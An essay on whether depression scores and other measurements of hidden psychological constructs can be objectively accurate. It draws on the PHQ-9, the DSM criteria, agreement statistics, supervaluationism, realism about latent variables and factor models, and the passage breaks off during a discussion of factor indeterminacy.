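# Whether models of depression and other hidden psychological constructs can be objectively accurate

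## Depression as a hidden construct, and what "accurate" can mean

Major depressive disorder, or depression, is a common and often recurrent mental disorder. People who have it feel low or lose interest in things for weeks at a time, and most also sleep, eat, move or think differently. Clinicians diagnose it by talking to people and observing them. They have few simple tests, and none like the blood test that identifies an infection (Christensen, 2026, *Radical changes could be coming to ‘psychiatry’s bible’*). *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement* (Fried, Flake and Robinaugh, 2022) reports that, despite sizeable efforts, researchers have found no biological marker that explains enough of the variation in diagnosis to be clinically useful. The American Psychiatric Association wants its next diagnostic manual to have a place for such markers,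 but a leader of that project conceded that some promising ones "may not yet be ready" for patient care (Psychiatric Times, 2026, *A New and Improved DSM*).

Every measurement of depression relies on answers to questions, on behaviour, and on someone's judgement of both. Psychologists and psychiatrists have published more than 280 instruments for measuring depression in the past century. Doctors use the results to decide whom to treat, drug companies use them to show that a drug works, and AI developers have begun to use them as targets. They all treat the results as facts about patients, but it is harder to say whether they are facts and what would make one of them wrong.

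In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman with a six-week-old baby fills in the PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire that scores nine depressive symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). She gives 3 for poor sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for poor appetite, 2 for trouble concentrating, and 1 each for low mood and loss of interest. Her total is 12, above the usual screening cut-off of 10, so she screens positive. The next day a clinician interviews her, attributes the poor sleep and tiredness to the baby, and learns that her low mood comes on some days and then lifts. The clinician concludes that she does not have major depression, which raises the question of which result is wrong.

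*The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001), which introduced the questionnaire, reports disagreements of this sort. It compared the scores of 580 primary care patients with telephone interviews by mental health professionals who did not know the scores. The interviewers diagnosed major depression in 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, gave another 34 a milder diagnosis, and found no depressive disorder in the remaining 33.

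When an interview and a questionnaire disagree, the two results alone do not show which one to correct. Fried and colleagues use the example of a sleepless parent of a newborn to explain why the two methods diverge. The interviewer can ask follow-up questions and knows about the baby, which is a reason to favor the interview. But they also give reasons for caution. People may be franker on paper than face to face, and interviewers can be overconfident and look for evidence that confirms a first impression.

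### Constructs, indicators and latent variables

Depression is a construct, which is a psychological attribute that psychologists infer rather than observe directly. The evidence they observe, such as an answer on a questionnaire or noticeably slowed speech, is called an indicator. Petersen's textbook chapter *Constructs* lists low mood, low energy, poor sleep and changes in appetite as possible indicators of depression.

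To get from indicators to the construct, researchers often fit a statistical model with a latent variable in it, an unobserved quantity that is supposed to account for the pattern of observed answers. In the simplest version each answer $x_i$ depends on the latent variable $\eta$ and on error:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly answer $i$ moves with the latent variable, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the effect of everything else on the answer, such as a crying baby. Psychologists call this a reflective model, because the answers reflect the latent variable. If the woman's $\eta$ rises, the model predicts that all her answers will tend to rise.

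"Construct" and "latent variable" are easy to use interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. The construct is the attribute a psychologist claims to study, while the latent variable is a term in an equation. A researcher who estimates the latent variable $\eta$ to three decimal places still has to argue that $\eta$ is depression rather than general misery, poor health or a habit of giving high answers.

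### From symptoms to a diagnosis

The most influential definition of depression comes from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The 2022 text revision of the fifth edition (DSM-5, 2013) left the depression criteria unchanged. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints them in full. A person must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two-week period, and the symptoms must be a change from how the person functioned before. The nine symptoms are depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, insomnia or oversleeping, agitation or slowing that others can see, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, poor concentration or indecision, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. At least one of the five must be depressed mood or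 loss of interest or pleasure. Most of the symptoms must be present nearly every day.

The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair the person's work, social life or other important activities. The clinician must rule out drugs and other medical conditions as the cause, consider whether a psychotic disorder better explains the episode, and check that the person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode. If the person has recently suffered a serious loss, the clinician must decide whether they have depression as well as a normal reaction to the loss. According to the manual, this decision "inevitably requires the exercise of clinical judgement".

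A rule of this form covers very different people. There are 256 ways to meet five or more of nine criteria, but 29 of them include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest and so don't qualify. That leaves 227 combinations, the same number given in *Trees in the Forest of Depression* (Schwartz, 2026). This count understates the variety, because several criteria can be met by opposite symptoms. One patient can qualify with depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and worthlessness, and another with loss of interest, weight gain, oversleeping, slowed movement and fatigue. These patients meet three of the same criteria but have no symptoms in common.

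The PHQ-9 covers the same nine symptoms, and there are two ways to score it. One is to add up the answers, for a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke and colleagues set the severity bands at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because such numbers are "simple for clinicians to remember" and partly because other cut points made no noticeable difference to their results. The other way imitates the DSM rule: five symptoms on at least "more than half the days", one of them low mood or loss of interest, with any thoughts of death or self-harm counting however rare. The DSM wording is "nearly every day", but when Kroenke and colleagues held to that, the questionnaire picked up only 37% of the patients whom the interviewers had diagnosed. The looser wording picked up 73%. (Researchers who do not want to ask about self-harm often use the PHQ-8, which drops that item.)

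The two scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same answer sheet, even before a clinician is involved. The woman with the baby has a total score of 12, which is positive. Her result by symptom count is negative, because she has four symptoms on more than half the days and neither low mood nor loss of interest is among them.

In a structured diagnostic interview, the interviewer asks set questions, codes each symptom as present or absent, asks about impairment and then applies an explicit rule. The interviewers in the 2001 study also asked patients the nine PHQ questions again by telephone. The average total was 5.03, compared with 5.08 on paper, so patients as a group were not reporting fewer symptoms to the interviewers. The questionnaire flagged 103 people, while the interviewers diagnosed only 41 (the 36 above, and 5 who had scored below 10). This difference probably has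 more to do with how each method converts symptom reports into a result than with what patients reported.

The Hamilton scale is older than either and has a different purpose. Hamilton (1960), in *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)*, designed it to rate how ill inpatients were when they already had a diagnosis. A clinician rates 17 items and adds up the scores; on the published form, a total of 14 to 18 means moderate depression and 23 or more means very severe depression. The scale includes items that the DSM list lacks, such as loss of libido, preoccupation with bodily health and lack of insight into one's own condition. Bagby, Ryder, Schuller and colleagues (2004), in *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, concluded that its conception of depression was decades old and "at best, only partly related" to that of the DSM's fourth edition. According to Fried and colleagues, more than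 90% of antidepressant trials still use it.

### Three things that "accurate" can mean

When someone calls a depression score accurate, they may mean that it matches an attribute the person has. This can be called attribute accuracy. It is what people usually mean when they call a bathroom scale accurate: the body has some mass whether or not anybody weighs it, and the reading is right if it comes close. For the woman with the baby, attribute accuracy would require some fact about her, independent of both the questionnaire and the interview, that makes one of them right. There may be such a fact, but one would have to say what kind of fact it is before looking for it. The DSM does not help much with this, because it is meant to describe symptoms without assuming a theory of what causes them.

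Most published accuracy figures measure agreement with a reference standard, which is the measurement that researchers treat as correct when they score another measurement. Kroenke and colleagues used the interview as their reference standard and called it the "criterion standard". That choice makes the woman's questionnaire result a false positive. If they had instead treated a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more as the standard, the same table would have shown that interviewers missed 67 of 103 cases. The table can't establish which measurement should be the standard, so anyone who prefers the interview needs a reason from outside the table.

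A reference standard can also change while patients stay the same. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016) describes one such change. Under DSM-IV, clinicians did not diagnose major depression if bereavement better explained the symptoms, unless the symptoms lasted more than two months or included certain grave features, such as suicidal thoughts or marked impairment. DSM-5 replaced that exclusion with a note about clinical judgement. Suppose a widower has five symptoms and considerable distress three weeks after his wife's death, but none of the grave features. He would not have been diagnosed under DSM-IV, but a clinician using DSM-5 may decide that he has major depression. A questionnaire that flags him as depressed could therefore go from wrong to right even though neither the questionnaire nor his condition has changed.

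Predictive accuracy, the last of the three, means that a score forecasts something people can observe without first deciding who is depressed, such as whether a patient will be back at work or in hospital in six months. Kroenke and colleagues did something similar when they correlated PHQ-9 totals with days lost to disability (0.39) and visits to the doctor (0.24). But patients estimated both for the previous three months, so these correlations don't show that the scores predict later outcomes.

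Predictions can be checked against what happens later, but a measure can predict well without measuring depression. Suppose a follow-up study found that people like the woman with the baby, who are positive on the questionnaire and negative at interview, miss far more work over the next six months than people who are negative on both. The questionnaire would then carry useful information that the interviewers had discarded. That would not show that these people were depressed, since parents who do not sleep miss work too. Last year's sick leave might predict this year's better than any symptom scale, but it is not a measure of depression.

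### Reliability, validity and the usual statistics

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. In the 2001 study, the paper and telephone versions of the PHQ-9 correlated at 0.84, which is high. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people say it captures, though theorists dispute exactly what that means. Fried and colleagues adopt the definition in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Under this definition, the PHQ-9 could be valid for deciding whom to interview but invalid for estimating how many people have depression. Theorists agree that reliability is not enough for validity, since patients could report their year of birth with near-perfect consistency and it still wouldn't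 measure their mood.

Sensitivity and specificity describe agreement between a test and a yes-or-no reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of reference-positive people whom the test flags. The interviewers diagnosed major depression in 41 patients, 36 of whom had scored 10 or more, so sensitivity was 36/41, or 88%. Specificity is the share of reference-negative people whom the test clears. It was 472/539, also 88%. Most positive results were still false because only 7% of these patients had major depression on interview. The 12% error rate among the 539 patients without it produced 67 false positives, compared with 36 true positives.

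Both figures depend on the cut-off. Raising it from 10 to 15 lowered sensitivity to 68% and raised specificity to 95%. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a single cut-off. It is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The PHQ-9 reached 0.95, but a five-item scale of general mental health reached 0.93 in the same patients, so a high AUC is not proof that a test measures depression in particular.

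Researchers mostly use kappa to measure agreement between two raters who sort people into categories. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients. Each diagnoses depression in 20 of them, and 9 patients get the diagnosis from both clinicians.

| | B: depressed | B: not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: depressed | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| A: not depressed | 11 | 69 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

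They agree on 9 + 69 = 78 patients, and 78% sounds respectable. But two clinicians who handed out 20 diagnoses each at random would also agree often, mainly because most patients would get no diagnosis from either. They would both say yes in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both say no in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

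$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.10}{0.32} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means agreement is worse than chance. In the example, each clinician confirms fewer than half of the other's diagnoses, even though they agree on 78% of patients. Kappa also depends on how common the diagnosis is. If each clinician had diagnosed depression in 50 patients and they had again agreed on 78, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.56.

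When raters give numbers instead of categories, as on the Hamilton scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things being rated, rather than from the raters or error. Suppose several clinicians rate a group of patients, and the ratings have a total variance of 50. If 30 of that comes from real differences between the patients, 5 from some clinicians' habit of scoring high, and 15 from unexplained scatter, the ICC is 30/50 = 0.6. The same clinicians would get a lower ICC with patients who were all about equally ill, because those patients would differ less.

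Neither kappa nor the ICC directly measures attribute accuracy. Two clinicians who trained under the same teacher can make the same mistake and still have a high kappa.

### What "fundamental" means

Much of the doubt about attribute accuracy comes from a suspicion that nothing can be accurate about depression because depression is not fundamental. A fundamental construct would be a basic unit of nature, not built from or reducible to other things. Many things people measure are non-fundamental, in different ways.

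Temperature is reducible. In a dilute gas, it is proportional to the average translational kinetic energy of the molecules, and a full description of every molecule's motion leaves no further fact about how hot the gas is.

Socioeconomic status is a composite. In Petersen's example, researchers may define it as a weighted combination of education, occupational prestige and income. This reverses the direction of the earlier equation, because the indicators make up the construct instead of reflecting it. A pay increase can raise a person's status even if their education does not change, and a researcher who replaces income with wealth changes what "socioeconomic status" refers to in that study.

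A legal poverty line is partly a matter of decision. A government might set it at an income of 20,000 a year for a given household, and could have chosen 21,000. The household's income is an ordinary fact, and once the line is set, so is whether that income falls below it.

Depression has something in common with temperature, with composite scores and with conventions. Psychiatrists who look forward to a biological marker hope depression will turn out to be somewhat like temperature. A PHQ-9 total is arithmetically a composite, since it sums the scores of nine items. The diagnostic threshold is a convention, in that a committee chose five symptoms out of nine and might have chosen four or six. None of these similarities shows by itself that depression is unreal.

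## Does accuracy need a real attribute behind the score?

A sceptic can turn the suspicion that depression is not fundamental into an argument against every measurement of it:

1. A score is accurate only if there is a fact for it to match.
2. Only fundamental things supply facts of that kind.
3. Depression is not fundamental.
4. Therefore no score, interview or model of depression is accurate.

The first premise just defines attribute accuracy. The third is hard to dispute, since depression is not a fundamental physical property like electric charge. The second premise is false. Temperature is not fundamental either, yet a thermometer that reads 15°C in a room at 20°C is wrong by five degrees. Explaining temperature as the motion of molecules clarifies what the thermometer got wrong, but doesn't make its reading correct. Income is even further from fundamental physics, since it depends on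 contracts, banks and tax law, yet a tax office can get someone's income wrong.

The sceptic can drop the second premise and argue from imprecision instead. Several exact definitions of depression fit both the evidence and the way people use the word, and no fact makes one of them the correct one. So when a patient has depression under one of these definitions but not another, no fact settles whether the patient has it, and a model can't be right or wrong about it. The recently widowed man who did not qualify under DSM-IV but may qualify under DSM-5 is one such patient. This argument is much better than the first, but it applies only to patients who meet some of the definitions and not others.

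### What stays true under every admissible definition

An exact definition is admissible if both the evidence and ordinary usage allow it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three admissible definitions of depression, which require four, five or six of the nine DSM symptoms. All three keep the other DSM requirements, including the one that low mood or loss of interest be among the symptoms. Four hypothetical patients meet all those other requirements:

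| Patient | Symptoms | Needs four | Needs five | Needs six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Carla | 4 | yes | no | no |
| Dev | 1 | no | no | no |

Ana has depression under every definition and Dev under none. A chatbot that says Ana doesn't have depression is wrong whichever threshold is used. The definitions disagree about Ben and Carla. "Ben has depression" is true under two definitions and false under the third, so on this view it is neither true nor false. "Ben meets the five-symptom rule" is simply true, because it names its definition.

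Philosophers call this treatment supervaluationism and developed it for vague words such as "bald" and "heap". It has the odd consequence that "Ben either has depression or doesn't" is true under every definition, while "Ben has depression" and "Ben doesn't have depression" are each true under only some. The facts alone therefore don't settle whether Ben has depression, and someone who must answer yes or no has to make a choice.

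Comparisons of severity work in a similar way. Suppose severity is a weighted sum of the answers to the nine PHQ-9 items:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

The standard total gives every item a weight of 1, but other positive weights may be just as defensible. If one patient scores at least as high as another on every item and higher on at least one, the first is more severe under any positive weights. So if the woman with the six-week-old baby gives the same answers next month except that her low mood has gone from 1 to 3, she has got worse, whatever the weights. But suppose a man gives 3 for low mood, 3 for thoughts of death, and 0 for the rest. His total is 6, and her original total is 12. If those two items had triple the weight, he would score 18 and she would score 14. Unless there is some reason to prefer one set of weights, there is no fact about which of them is more depressed.

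The same reasoning limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose 75 of 100 patients have the same status under every admissible definition and 25 do not. A model that classifies 70 of the 75 correctly is wrong about the other five under every definition, and its overall accuracy is between 70% and 95%, depending on the definition. A published figure of 88% would be its accuracy under one of those definitions.

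A second model gets only 60 of the 75 right. The first model is more accurate under every definition if the two disagree about fewer than ten of the 25 borderline patients. If they disagree about more than ten, some definition might put the second model ahead. So it can be a fact that one model is more accurate than another even when neither has a single true accuracy.

The woman with the baby meets none of the three definitions in the table, because neither low mood nor loss of interest is among her frequent symptoms. She would count as depressed only if a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more were an admissible definition. That is doubtful, because people don't ordinarily call someone depressed if their mood and interest are fine on most days. Her case is therefore less borderline than it may seem, and there is reason to agree with the interviewer even without treating interviews as the standard.

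The main weakness of this approach is that deciding which definitions are admissible takes judgement. Three symptoms might be enough, for example, or low mood might not be essential in every culture. A theorist who admits enough definitions will leave no clear cases. But doubt about whether to admit a three-symptom rule doesn't make the chatbot right to have cleared Ana.

### Can research narrow the definitions down?

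The sceptic assumes that nothing in the world selects a definition, but Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave psychologists a reason to hope that something will. They wanted to explain how a test could be valid when there was no unquestioned standard to compare it with. They answered that scientists make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the system of these laws a nomological network. The laws can connect observable things with each other, constructs with observable things, or constructs with other constructs.

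They illustrated this with an invented test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. The anxiety interpretation is better supported because current theory predicts the whole pattern of correlations, including the near-zero ones, and not because any single comparison serves as the standard.

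A network for depression would include laws about sleep, work, relapse and response to treatment, and a test would be accurate to the extent that its scores follow those laws. This account's main strength is that it lets psychologists overrule the standard they started with, as physicists did when they came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch.

Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct has several admissible definitions because "our incomplete knowledge of the laws of nature produces a vagueness in our constructs." They expected to be able to say what anxiety is once they knew all the laws involving it. If they were right, the set of admissible definitions of depression should shrink as psychiatrists learn more. *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) argues instead that constructs are vague because psychological phenomena are themselves composite and variable, and that better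 research practices will not change this. On that view, a researcher who defines depression more precisely leaves out part of what the word covers.

The main objection to the network account is that psychology hardly has any networks. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom says it has "nomological sketchwork" instead, loose connections between loosely defined ideas that are consistent with too many interpretations. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the difficulty themselves. In their example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Something similar could happen with the Hamilton scale, which counts loss of libido and preoccupation with bodily health. The same findings will support the scale for a psychiatrist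 who includes these symptoms in depression and count against it for one who follows the DSM list.

### Does a score need a cause?

Realists think that psychologists need more than a network. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) start from the fact that measurement models allow for mistakes. Suppose a psychologist fits a model to test answers and concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane. Under the model, this conclusion could be wrong, and a statistician can calculate the probability of the mistake for given true levels of intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues argue that "there must be something to be wrong about", so the psychologist is committed to John and Jane having true levels of intelligence.

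They find operationalism the least plausible alternative. It holds that a construct is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. An operationalist would have to say that the PHQ-8 and the PHQ-9 measure different things because one has an extra question. Adaptive tests, which choose each person's next question based on their previous answers, would make no sense, because two people who got different questions would have scores on different constructs. Most psychologists who use these tests believe they are comparing people on the same attribute, and realism explains why that belief is justified.

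*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, so correlation is not enough. For example, if PHQ-9 scores on a maternity ward differed only because some babies sleep and others don't, the questionnaire would not be a valid measure of depression there, however well the scores correlated with clinicians' diagnoses.

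But the argument from error proves less than the definition requires. It shows that there must be something to be wrong about, but this doesn't have to be a single cause of the answers. A clerk who enters a family's income as 80,000 when it is 30,000 gets their socioeconomic status wrong, even though that status is a composite of income and other things and doesn't cause them. Borsboom and colleagues accept that researchers can use such composites without being realists about them. In a footnote, they leave open whether the symptoms in DSM-IV reflect a disorder or constitute it. If the symptoms constitute the disorder, a depression score can still be wrong about them, but it does not pass the causal test for an underlying attribute.

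They also concede that the usual models describe differences between people. A model fitted to many people's answers on one occasion may support the claim that people with more depression sleep worse than people with less, but it doesn't follow that depression keeps any one of them awake. Height is different because a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. If Einstein wears platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. To establish this for depression, psychologists would have to measure the same people repeatedly, not just survey many people once.

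### Believing in the attribute or only in the fit

Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, defends a more modest realism. A researcher can propose a model with a latent variable while remaining agnostic about whether anything corresponds to it, as people normally do with hypotheses. But the researcher must believe that evidence could in principle justify claims about unobservable things, which Hood calls minimal epistemic realism. His example is a pair of psychologists who tested whether a general intelligence factor appeared in both simulated and real data. Those tests would have made little sense if no result could have counted in favor of the factor.

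Hood thinks that estimating a particular person's ability requires believing that the ability exists. By the same reasoning, a researcher could fit a latent variable to PHQ-9 answers while undecided about whether depression is a real attribute, but would have to believe it is to report that a certain patient's depression is one standard deviation above average. His later article, *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism* (2013), adds that psychologists presuppose minimal realism when they switch from studying mainly groups to studying mainly individuals.

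Peterson replies in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* that researchers can do all of this while believing only that their models are empirically adequate, meaning that they fit the observations. Peterson's example uses 1,200 people's answers to 12 questions about whether their work meets their psychological needs. A common rule for assigning questions to needs keeps all 12, while another, which some textbooks allow for large samples, keeps only six. Both resulting models passed the usual tests of fit. Peterson considers them incompatible, so if the data justified believing that each was true, they would also justify believing that each was false. Researchers can believe that both models fit without this contradiction.

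The two models may be compatible. They conflict if the questions define the need, but a realist would say that a short questionnaire and a long one can measure the same need, as two thermometers can measure the same temperature. Hood also claims only that evidence could in principle justify belief in an attribute, and one data set that fails to do so does not refute that claim. Peterson is more convincing on the narrower point that psychologists can choose, test and use models without settling whether the latent variable is real.

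For depression, an empiricist keeps predictive accuracy and gives up attribute accuracy. An empiricist can say that the questionnaire predicted the woman's sick leave and the interview didn't, or the reverse, but won't say that either one matched a hidden state. Predictive accuracy may be enough for a health service that wants to plan staffing. It is less satisfying for a clinician, who needs to decide whether to treat depression or find somebody to hold the baby at night.

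### Clusters of properties and practical kinds

Realists and empiricists both tend to picture an attribute as one thing behind many answers. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an alternative for biological species, which he described as homeostatic property clusters. Members of a species share most of a cluster of properties, though perhaps no single property belongs to all of them. The properties keep occurring together because of something such as interbreeding.

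Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, consider whether psychiatric disorders are clusters held together by causal mechanisms. They reject the idea that each disorder has an essence, as gold has its atomic number, because disorders have many causes and fuzzy edges. They also reject the view that culture alone defines disorders, because that view leaves no room for shared physiological mechanisms. The cluster view avoids both problems. A cluster can be real without being fundamental, and it can have borderline members, as species do.

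Supporters of this view disagree about why the features of a disorder cluster. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that, for diseases in general, an underlying pathology explains why certain symptoms, biological signs, responses to treatment and outcomes tend to occur together. In *Philosophy of psychiatry*, Faul (2024) describes both the cluster view and the symptom network theory. On the network theory, a mental disorder has no common pathology behind it. The symptoms cause each other, and the disorder consists of the symptoms and the relations between them. For example, someone sleeps badly, is too tired to concentrate, falls behind at work, feels worthless, and lies awake worrying about it.

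Under these two versions, an accurate score for the woman with the baby depends on different facts. It depends on whether she has the pathology if depression is a common pathology, and on whether her symptoms have begun to sustain each other if it is a network. If she would recover within a week or so of the baby starting to sleep through the night, the baby was keeping her symptoms going. If she would still lie awake, feel exhausted and lose interest in things, the symptoms are sustaining each other. There may well be a fact about which would happen even if nobody ever finds it out, but neither the questionnaire nor the interview measures it directly.

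The main difficulty for the cluster view is that causal mechanisms have no clear boundaries. Poor sleep interacts with mood, but also with pain, alcohol and shift work. One researcher might group everyone whose symptoms sustain each other, while another might separate people whose trouble starts with sleep from those whose trouble starts with grief. Both groupings would correspond to real causes. Mechanisms can therefore rule out many definitions of depression and still leave more than one acceptable.

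Peter Zachar, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, had earlier proposed a way to choose among the definitions that remain. He regards psychiatric categories as practical kinds, which people should judge by how well they serve purposes such as choosing a treatment or predicting how an illness will develop. The best argument for this view is that the purposes differ. A crisis line may prefer a broad definition because it wants to miss as few suicidal callers as possible, while a team running a drug trial may prefer a narrow one so that its patients resemble each other.

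Accuracy can still be objective if psychological constructs are practical kinds. If a clinic wants the definition that best predicts who will recover without treatment, patients' outcomes determine which definition that is, and the clinic can get it wrong. Facts about patients don't, however, settle which purpose the clinic should choose.

Critics ask why a practical kind is useful. If a category predicts recovery year after year, there is presumably a reason, and the obvious one is that the category corresponds to a real mechanism. In that case, its practical success is evidence for something like a property cluster. If there is no reason, it is unclear why anyone should expect the success to continue. Usefulness also depends on who is using the category. An insurer, a patient and a drug company could reasonably want three different definitions, and Zachar's view does not by itself determine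 whose purpose should come first.

### Is depression a quantity?

Researchers who report that a patient's depression fell by six points assume that depression comes in amounts. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that they have no evidence for this. Length is a quantity because lengths add up. Two one-metre rods laid end to end reach as far as one two-metre rod, and the difference between three metres and two is the same as between two and one. Nobody has demonstrated anything comparable for depression. Some people may be more depressed than others without the differences between them having any size. Hood reports that Michell calls psychometrics a "pathological science" because psychologists take quantity for granted and disguise that they do.

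*Psychometrics is not measurement* (Uher, 2021) goes further and argues that psychometricians only model data. Uher says they treat a construct as its indicators in the statistics, then as a real attribute when they interpret the results. She also says psychologists confuse constructs, which are ideas people make up, with the feelings and behavior those ideas refer to. She does not deny that the feelings and behavior are real, and she describes her position as close to critical realism, which holds that researchers can know about a real world but only through human concepts and practices.

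Hood answers that much of ordinary science would fail Michell's criteria, and that Michell never makes clear what counts as pathological. This may be a fair reply to the charge of pathology, but it is not evidence that depression is a quantity. It is more useful to ask which results would still hold if depression were not a quantity.

Suppose PHQ-9 totals only put patients in the right order. Then any rescaling that keeps the order, such as taking the square root of every total, is as good as the original. Two patients in one group score 0 and 16, and two in another group score 4 and 9. The first group has the higher average, 8 against 6.5. After taking square roots, the first group's scores are 0 and 4 and the second group's are 2 and 3, so the second group's average is higher, 2.5 against 2. If only the order is real, there is no fact about which group is more depressed on average.

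This is a serious problem for drug trials that compare average changes on the Hamilton scale, and for intraclass correlations, which divide up variance and so depend on the size of differences. It is not a problem for classification. The PHQ-9's AUC of 0.95 would not change after any such rescaling, because it depends only on the order of patients' scores. Sensitivity and specificity would also stay the same, as long as the cut-off moved with the scores. So even if Michell is right about quantity, a model could still be objectively wrong to clear Ana.

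Even the assumption that all patients can be ranked by how depressed they are is a strong one. Different weights can reverse the ranking of the woman with the baby and the man with thoughts of death, so depression may have only a partial order, in which some pairs of patients have a definite ranking and others don't.

### When people respond to the label

People may change because they know about their diagnoses, and those changes may lead experts to revise the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking called these looping effects. Measuring the temperature of water doesn't raise this problem. His best-known example was multiple personality. After therapists and the media made the diagnosis famous, many more people came to have it, often in more elaborate forms than before.

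Screening someone for depression can help change what the screening measures. Suppose the doctor tells the woman with the baby that she has screened positive. She might decide that she is ill, stop seeing her friends, and score 17 a month later. Or she might show the result to her mother, who starts taking the baby two nights a week, and score 5 instead.

Looping can affect a score in several ways that are easy to confuse. The diagnosis may make her more or less depressed, so her scores before and after it may differ and both be accurate. Or she may learn to describe the same tiredness as a symptom, and then her score will rise although her condition hasn't changed. Across a society, looping may change what people are willing to call depression, and therefore which definitions are admissible. A rise in average PHQ-9 scores after a public awareness campaign could come from any of these, and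 we can't tell which from the scores alone.

There can still be facts about who is depressed. *Philosophy of Psychiatry* (Tsou, 2021), which defends a realist view of mental disorders, discusses looping effects together with the question of how stable disorders are, which seems right. Something can change because people talk about it and still be in a definite state on a given day, as share prices are. But claims about accuracy then need a date and a population. A model fitted to patients' answers in 2001 might describe those patients correctly but today's patients badly, if people have since learned to talk about their tiredness differently.

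## What patterns in questionnaire answers can and cannot settle

People who report poor sleep on a depression questionnaire also tend to report fatigue, low mood and feelings of worthlessness. Researchers often explain these correlations with a latent variable, an unobserved attribute that influences the answers. The correlations rule out some explanations, but very different causes can produce the same correlations. Researchers therefore can't conclude that they have found such an attribute just because their model fits thousands of answer sheets. Even a correct model may not determine how depressed a particular patient is.

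### The one-factor model

In the simplest latent variable model, $x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$, researchers usually rescale the answers and the latent variable, which they also call a factor, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They assume that the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another. The loading $\lambda_i$ is then the correlation between answer $i$ and the factor, and any two answers correlate only because both depend on the factor:

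$$\text{corr}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

If poor sleep and fatigue both have loadings of 0.6, they correlate at 0.36. Among people who all have the same value of $\eta$, the correlation is zero. Their answers differ only because of the errors, which are unrelated, so knowing that one of these people sleeps badly doesn't help predict whether they are tired. Psychologists call this local independence. It is a strong assumption about sleep and fatigue, because a crying baby can cause both.

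Questionnaire answers can show that a one-factor model is wrong. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, gives the example of four test items with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The model implies that any two items correlate at the product of their loadings, which is 0.48 for the first and second, 0.20 for the third and fourth, 0.40 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and fourth. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.20 gives 0.096, and so does multiplying 0.40 by 0.24, because both products contain all four loadings. If the two products were clearly different in a large set of real answers, a single factor could not explain the correlations. A one-factor model of the PHQ-9 can fail many such tests, because it has to account for 36 correlations among nine items with only nine loadings.

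If a common factor model fit the answers poorly, that would count against their having a common cause. But a good fit can't verify a common cause, because other causal structures can produce the same correlations, as Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) point out in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*. They still favor interpreting the factor as a cause when there is good reason to expect one. Without that interpretation, they argue, it is hard to justify treating what the answers share as the attribute and everything else as error.

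### Two sets of scores for the same answers

Even if the model fits perfectly and the sample is large enough to leave no doubt about the loadings, a researcher can't work out each person's $\eta$, because many different sets of scores fit the same answers equally well. The mathematician Edwin Wilson noticed this problem, now called factor indeterminacy, in 1928.

The best estimate of the factor is a weighted sum of the answers, $\hat\eta$. Its variance, $R^2$, is the share of the factor's variance that the answers predict. The factor has a variance of 1, so something else must supply the remaining $1 - R^2$:

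$$\eta = \hat\eta + u$$

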